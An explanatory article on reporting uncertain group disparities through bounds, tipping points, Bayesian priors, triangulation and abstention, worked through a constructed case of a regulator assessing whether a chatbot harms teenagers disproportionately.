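Even a rough range for a group's exposure can show whether a system harms that group disproportionately. In this constructed case, a regulator has 250 reports of a chatbot harming a user over one year, and 30 of them (12%) concern teenagers. Surveys and company disclosures suggest that teenagers account for between 3% and 8% of conversations. At 3%, the rate ratio between teenagers and everyone else is

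(12 ÷ 88) ÷ (3 ÷ 97) ≈ 4.4

and at 8% it is

(12 ÷ 88) ÷ (8 ÷ 92) ≈ 1.6

Teenagers suffer harm at 1.6 to 4.4 times the rate of other users, provided that harms to both groups are equally likely to be recorded. The disparity would disappear only at a tipping point where teenagers accounted for 12% of conversations, the same as their share of the harms. Anyone who doubts the disparity would have to argue that even the highest exposure estimate missed more than a third of teenagers' conversations.

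With 30 reports out of 250, the 95% interval for teenagers' share of the harms is about 8.5% to 16.6%. Accounting for this chance variation widens the range for the rate ratio to between 1.07 and 6.5. The ranges below don't account for chance unless noted.

### How recording can reverse the result

Parents may report harm to a teenager that an adult would have kept quiet about, and journalists may be more likely to cover it. If a harm to a teenager is twice as likely to be recorded as a harm to anyone else, the true rate ratio is half as large, between 0.8 and 2.2. Teenagers could then be at anywhere from slightly less risk than other users to about twice the risk. The next table repeats the calculation for other recording ratios (the recording probability for teenagers' harms divided by that for everyone else's).

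| Recording ratio | Rate ratio at 3% to 8% of conversations | Exposure share at which the disparity disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 to 1.6 | 12.0% |
| 1.5 | 2.9 to 1.05 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 2.2 to 0.8 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 1.5 to 0.5 | 4.3% |
| 4 | 1.1 to 0.4 | 3.3% |

Teenagers are at higher risk across the whole exposure range if the recording ratio is below about 1.57. Publishing that threshold is more useful than a footnote saying that equal recording was assumed, because readers can judge whether 1.57 is plausible.

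For some groups, though, assuming equal recording probably understates the disparity. Kraemer and Benton's data suggest that police coded only about a third of the wheelchairs in fatal pedestrian crashes. If harms to a group were half as likely as other harms to be recorded under the right label, the ratio in this case would be between 3.1 and 8.8.

### Bounds, from weak assumptions to strong ones

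*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes a way to report such results. The analyst first calculates what the data allow under the weakest assumptions, then adds stronger ones and recalculates. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as assumptions get stronger, so readers should be able to see how much each assumption changes the result.

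The simplest example is a survey with missing results. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) discusses an HIV survey of 787 people with 52 positive results, 699 negative results and 36 missing ones. If none of the missing results were positive, 6.6% of the sample had HIV, and if all of them were, 11.2% did. The width of this range, 4.6 percentage points, is the share of results that are missing. Assuming that the people with missing results resemble the rest gives a single figure, 6.9%, but the survey data can't be used to test that assumption. A survey ten times as large with the same share missing would leave a range just as wide.

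The same approach applied to the chatbot case gives these bounds.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Rate ratio |
|---|---|
| None beyond the counts | Any value |
| Teenagers account for 3% to 8% of conversations | Any value |
| Neither group's harms are more than twice as likely to reach the records as the other's | 0.8 to 8.8 |
| Teenagers' harms are at least as likely to reach the records | 0.8 to 4.4 |
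| Both groups' harms are equally likely to reach the records | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| Teenagers account for exactly 5% of conversations | 2.6 |

The exposure range alone can't show that harm rates differ, because a large enough difference in recording could explain any ratio. An analyst who published only the ratio of 2.6 would hide two assumptions that can't be tested with the reports.

Assumptions about direction are often easier to defend than exact values. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) used such an assumption to estimate the share of Italians who had caught the virus by 6 April 2020, when Italy had tested about 1.2% of its population. With no assumption about untested people, the infection rate could have been almost anything. The paper assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since tests went mainly to those with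 symptoms or known contact with an infected person. It also assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. Under these assumptions, the infection rate was between 0.3% and 51%. Even this very wide range was enough to show that at most 8.6% of infected Italians had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

In the chatbot case, a similar assumption would be enough to determine whether teenagers' rate of harm is higher or lower than other people's. If teenagers' harms were no more likely than other people's to be recorded, the rate ratio would be at least 1.6, with no upper limit. This assumption might hold for complaints that users have to file themselves, but probably not for news reports.

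### Priors on quantities the data cannot reveal

Bounds don't show which values inside the range are more plausible. An analyst who considers an exposure share of 5% much more plausible than 8% can include that judgment in a Bayesian analysis, with separate priors on the exposure share and the recording ratio. Oganisian (2026), in *Stress-Testing Assumptions*, recommends this approach for untestable assumptions in general, because Bayesian methods handle them like any other unknown.

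Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, both think there is a 95% probability that the exposure share is between 3% and 8%. They disagree only about recording. Neither favours any particular rate ratio in advance, and all their priors are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The results include chance variation.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 95% prior range for the recording ratio | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
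| Median rate ratio | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 95% interval | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.5 to 3.4 |
| Probability that teenagers are at higher risk | 95% | 71% |
| The same probability with 100 times as many reports | 97% | 73% |

In most Bayesian analyses, enough data would bring Ana and Ben together. Here 25,000 reports leave them almost as far apart as 250 did. The reports reveal only the odds that a recorded harm concerns a teenager, and those odds are a product:

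odds among recorded harms = odds among conversations × rate ratio × recording ratio

Collecting more reports makes the estimate of the product more precise but gives no information about how it divides into its three factors. The same is true of Gustafson's HIV survey. If the analyst starts by treating every possible share of positives among the missing results as equally likely, no amount of data will change that belief. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the general result that the data determine the range of possible values and the prior determines how likely each value in that range is.

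A Bayesian calculation can seem to confirm an assumption that it can't test. Gustafson gave equal weight to two models of the HIV survey, one that assumed that results were missing at random and one that didn't. After the data came in, the first had 79% of the weight. It gained weight only because its prior made a small number of missing results more likely; the test results themselves didn't affect the weights. Giving an assumption partial weight can still improve estimates. It reduced Gustafson's typical error by 16% when the assumption sometimes held, and increased it by 12% when the assumption never held.

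An estimate based on guessed inputs can also look like a measurement. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) split the expected loss from an automated system into the probability of failure, the probability that a failure causes harm, and the severity of the harm. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They assume a 0.9 probability of harm after a failure and a maximum loss of $500 million, and deduce that the probability of failure was about 98%. If they had assumed a maximum loss of $1 billion, they would have calculated about 49%.

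#### Choosing between bounds and priors

Greenland (2010), in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, argues for priors. A narrow range may exclude the true value, while one wide enough to be safe may be useless. The wide range also treats far-fetched values the same as likely ones. In the chatbot case, a rate ratio of 0.8 requires both the highest exposure share and the highest recording ratio. Ana puts the probability of a ratio that low or lower at about 1%, but the bounds don't show this.

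Manski argues for bounds because people who would never agree on a prior can still agree on weak assumptions and what follows from them. A company and a bereaved family's lawyer might both accept that teenagers account for 3% to 8% of conversations, but they are very unlikely to agree on a probability distribution for the recording ratio. If nobody has evidence for that distribution's shape, the 95% mostly reflects Ana's own beliefs.

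The choice between bounds and a Bayesian prior should depend on where the values describing measurement error come from. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* points out that the observed data can't supply these values, which usually come from outside sources such as validation studies. If someone has followed up a sample of teenagers and adults to see whose harms were recorded, a prior based on that study is better than bounds alone. If the recording ratio is a guess, the report should give the bounds first, then Bayesian results under at least two different priors.

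Even good outside evidence may not support a full Bayesian model. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* corrected US case counts by drawing test accuracy and other uncertain inputs from probability distributions. It didn't use a full Bayesian model, partly because the estimate might not have been identifiable without very strong priors.

### Using an audit, control events and a denominator together

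The regulator can check the result in two other ways. First, it can use complaints about server outages as a control event. If 5% of them come from teenagers, the rate ratio is 2.6, assuming the two groups' reporting habits are the same for harms as for outages. Second, it can run a disparity audit, reweighted to the mix of conversations teenagers have. Suppose it finds bad replies 1.2 times as often for teenagers as for adults. To turn that into a ratio of harms, the regulator also needs to know how much more or less likely a bad reply is to hurt a teenager than an adult. All these figures are hypothetical.

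| Evidence | Allowance for error | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed denominator | Exposure share of 3% to 8%, recording ratio of 1 to 2 | 0.8 to 4.4 |
| Outage complaints | Reporting habits distort the ratio by up to a factor of 2 | 1.3 to 5.2 |
| Audit | A bad reply is 0.75 to 2.5 times as likely to harm a teenager | 0.9 to 3.0 |

If all three ranges contain the true value, it lies where they overlap, between 1.3 and 3.0. This overlap establishes the direction, which the denominator alone could not. Manski gives a similar example in which three doctors' records put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it lies between 50% and 60%. The overlap depends on where the ranges lie rather than how narrow they are. Here the narrowest range, 40–70%, doesn't change the answer because the other two already limit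 it to 50–60%.

An overlap is no more reliable than its least reliable range. If each range were a 95% interval, the chance that all three contain the true value could be as low as 85%. A very narrow overlap may mean that one of the ranges is wrong.

#### Errors that the methods share

Epidemiologists call this use of several methods triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* requires that the methods address the same question, that their main biases are unrelated, and that the analyst states the expected direction of each bias where possible. Ideally, some of the biases point in opposite directions. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as something to plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick only the methods whose results agree.

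Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share an error. *Triangulation in biomedical research* warns that a misclassified outcome in one data source can bias several methods in the same direction. Here, the denominator and the outage complaints rely on the same 30 reports about teenagers. A newspaper campaign that prompted parents to report harm would raise both ratios, so their agreement would not be evidence that either is accurate.

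| Source of error | Reconstructed denominator | Outage complaints | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' harms reach the records more often | Affected | Affected, unless their outage complaints do too | Unaffected |
| Harm reports give the wrong age | Affected | Affected | Unaffected |
| Surveys misjudge how much teenagers use chatbots | Affected | Unaffected | Affected only if the surveys supply the weights |
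| Test conversations don't resemble teenagers' real ones | Unaffected | Unaffected | Affected |

The audit is therefore the best check on the other two. Comparing the denominator with the outage complaints checks only the exposure share, because the harm reports cancel out of the comparison.

### When the estimates disagree

Suppose instead that the audit found bad replies only 1.1 times as often for teenagers, while the outage complaints still gave 2.6. The regulator should first check whether chance could explain the gap. If the standard errors of the two logarithms are 0.15 and 0.21, then

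*z* = ln(2.6 ÷ 1.1) ÷ √(0.15² + 0.21²) ≈ 3.3

Chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) extends this check to models with many sources, comparing the direct evidence on each quantity with what the rest of the model implies. In an HIV model with 12 data sources, it found two studies that appeared to conflict with the others.

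Averaging the two estimates would give about 1.7, which neither method supports. Manski objects to a similar practice in climate science, where researchers often combine the results of many models into one projection. Averages tend to be more accurate than the typical model, but the usual measures of error guarantee this mathematically, so it isn't evidence that the average is close to the truth.

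The gap between 1.1 and 2.6 has at least two possible explanations. Teenagers' harms may be about 2.4 times as likely as adults' to reach the records, after allowing for how readily teenagers report outages. Or a bad reply may be 2.4 times as likely to hurt a teenager as an adult, in which case both estimates are correct but measure different things. The first explanation would mean teenagers face roughly the same risk as adults, while the second would call for safeguards designed for teenagers. To find out which is right, the company could randomly sample bad replies to both groups and ask what happened to the users afterwards.

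Dropping a source that disagrees with the others often makes the estimate worse. *A Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Approach to Estimate Disease Prevalence in Hard-To-Reach Populations* (2018) estimated hepatitis C prevalence in New York City from sources that disagreed about how many people inject drugs. Removing one source made the estimated number of current injectors implausibly low, and removing either of two others made it higher than removing any of the rest did. The researchers thought the first source's figure was slightly too high, but they hesitated to discard it because household surveys probably miss many people who inject drugs.

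Data on a group's size can conflict with the other evidence. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) reports that in an HIV model for men who have sex with men in Poland, the data on the number of these men were among the worst-fitting. The original analysis addressed the poor fit by modelling possible biases but did not formally measure the conflict.

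If the analyst can't explain why the estimates conflict, they should publish them side by side and specify what data would resolve the conflict. *Modeling of the HIV infection epidemic in the Netherlands* (2012) combined its sources in a single model, but some conflict remained, mainly over how common HIV was among migrant women in part of the country. The paper therefore recommended collecting more information about that group.

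### When to give no number

Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence in four tiers: direct measurement, a combination of partial sources, expert judgement, and abstention. They abstain when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or when the experts can't agree. They consider abstention a valid finding because it shows that the evidence can't support even an order-of-magnitude estimate.

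The factor of 100 is a sensible limit for totals and absolute rates, but it doesn't work well for comparisons. The range from 0.8 to 4.4 spans less than a factor of 6, but because it includes 1, it doesn't show which group is at greater risk. A range from 2 to 300 would exceed the limit and still show that the group is worse off. For a comparison, the analyst should check whether the range includes a value at which the decision would change.

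An analyst should also withhold a single best estimate if equally defensible priors lead to different conclusions, as Ana's and Ben's may, or if two methods give conflicting results and nobody knows why. The analyst can still publish the bounds in both cases.

#### Does abstaining protect a group or hide it?

One argument for abstaining is that a wrong estimate can harm the people it describes. An estimate that is too low gives false reassurance, while one that is too high may lead a company to shut the group out of the service, which for a wheelchair user could mean losing a way to get around. People also keep repeating numbers after the caveats have been forgotten. For example, the 7.5-point skin-tone gap in pedestrian detection still circulates, although the researchers' revision removed it.

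The argument against withholding an estimate is that readers take a blank for a zero. Mengesha and colleagues list this among the main problems with incident counts, and they expect harm to marginalised people to be among the least likely to enter the databases. Blanks also recur for the same groups. The American school assessment's minimum group size, for example, has left American Indian and Alaska Native students without a score in most states in some years. Withholding estimates can also reward secrecy, because an operator can avoid a bad figure for a group by not measuring its exposure.

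The second argument seems stronger when abstaining means leaving the group out of the report. But an analyst can withhold the estimate and still give the group its own line: "Wheelchair users: at least 2 injuries. No rate can be estimated because the operator has not published the number of its encounters with them." This avoids a misleading rate and shows readers who could supply the missing count.

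A regulator can also act without an estimate. When nobody can defend a prior, Manski favours minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Suppose a safeguard for teenagers has drawbacks that the regulator considers as bad as 10 harms, and would prevent between 4 and 40 harms. Introducing it could turn out worse than rejecting it by up to 6 harms (10 − 4), while rejecting it could turn out worse by up to 30 (40 − 10), so the rule favours introducing it. If the safeguard would instead prevent between 4 and 14 harms, rejecting it could be worse by at most 4, and the rule would favour rejection. The ends of the range determine the decision, so they need as much justification as a best estimate would.

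### What an adequate report contains

Lin and colleagues' proposed evaluation contract covers the question, the exposure and how events get into the data, but it doesn't call for ranges or tipping points. An analyst could therefore fill it in and still publish 2.6 without either. A fuller report on the constructed case would include the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the chatbot harm US users aged 13 to 17 more often than other US users in 2026? |
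| Unit | Harms per conversation |
| Counts | 30 reports about teenagers and 220 about others, after removing duplicates |
| Exposure range | Teenagers account for 3% to 8% of conversations, with the source of each figure |
| Assumptions | Teenagers' harms are 1 to 2 times as likely to reach the records |
| Result | Rate ratio of 0.8 to 4.4, or 0.5 to 6.5 with chance variation |
| Tipping point | The disparity disappears at an exposure share of 12% with equal recording, or 6.4% if teenagers' harms are twice as likely to reach the records |
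| Not estimated | The absolute harm rate, because total conversations are unknown |
| Privacy | No breakdown with fewer than 10 reports in a cell |

The last item matters because a small count can identify someone. If a table lists one wheelchair user injured by a robotaxi in Atlanta in March, the neighbours may know who it was and learn from the table how badly the person was hurt. Statistical agencies commonly withhold counts below a threshold such as 5 or 10. Hiding one cell isn't enough if readers can recover it by subtraction. If a report gives a total of 30 teenagers and hides one state's count, but the other states add up to 28, readers can work out that the hidden count is 2. The analyst must then hide a second cell or merge several states.

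Hiding counts widens the bounds. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1% of a fleet's encounters with pedestrians and 4 of 100 recorded injuries. The rate ratio is 4.1. If the report gives their count only as "1 to 4", the ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 4.1, so readers can no longer tell whether there is a disparity. Combining three years of data might lift the count above the threshold without identifying anyone. Otherwise, the operator could give the exact figures to independent researchers under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish the ratio.

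### Which missing figure to look for first

An analyst can rank missing figures by how much the bounds would narrow if each became known. Manski and Molinari's formula for the infection rate does this by splitting the width of the range into two parts:

width = (uncertainty about wrong negatives × share who tested negative) + (uncertainty about untested people × share untested)

With only 1.2% of Italians tested, test errors directly accounted for less than 0.4 percentage points of the range's width, while untested people accounted for about 50. Test accuracy still mattered, because the upper bound for untested people was the highest possible infection rate among tested people, which depended on how many negative results were wrong. If at most 10% of negative results had been wrong, instead of at most 40%, the upper bound for Italy would have fallen from 51% to about 26%. Recalculating the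 whole range for each missing figure is therefore a safer way to judge which matters most than relying on the formula.

For the chatbot case, that calculation starts with an exposure share of 3% to 8% and a recording ratio of 1 to 2.

| New information | Rate ratio | Highest value ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 to 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Ten times as many reports, 12% from teenagers | 0.8 to 4.4 | 5.6 |
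| Exposure share is 4% to 6% | 1.07 to 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Recording ratio is 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.05 to 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Both of these | 1.4 to 2.7 | 1.9 |

Collecting more reports would reduce only chance variation. Better information on exposure would narrow the range slightly more than better information on recording. Either would be enough to establish the direction of the difference, but only barely.

However, the analyst doesn't know in advance what a new survey will find. If it put the exposure share at 6% to 8%, the rate ratio would be 0.8 to 2.1. That range is narrower than the one for 4% to 6%, but it includes 1, so the direction would still be uncertain. In *Value of Information*, Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017) therefore average a study's benefit over all its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They applied this method to a model of HIV prevalence to find which inputs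 caused most of the uncertainty and how much precision a given amount of new data would add.

Those weights require priors, so even an analyst who publishes only bounds needs rough probabilities to decide what to measure next. If every exposure share from 3% to 8% is equally likely, learning the exact share has a 68% chance of settling the direction. Learning the exact recording ratio has a 57% chance if every value from 1 to 2 is equally likely. These chances are close enough that the analyst should probably start with whichever is easier to measure. A company that already estimates its users' ages can calculate teenagers' share of conversations from its logs, whereas measuring the recording ratio means finding people whose harms nobody reported.
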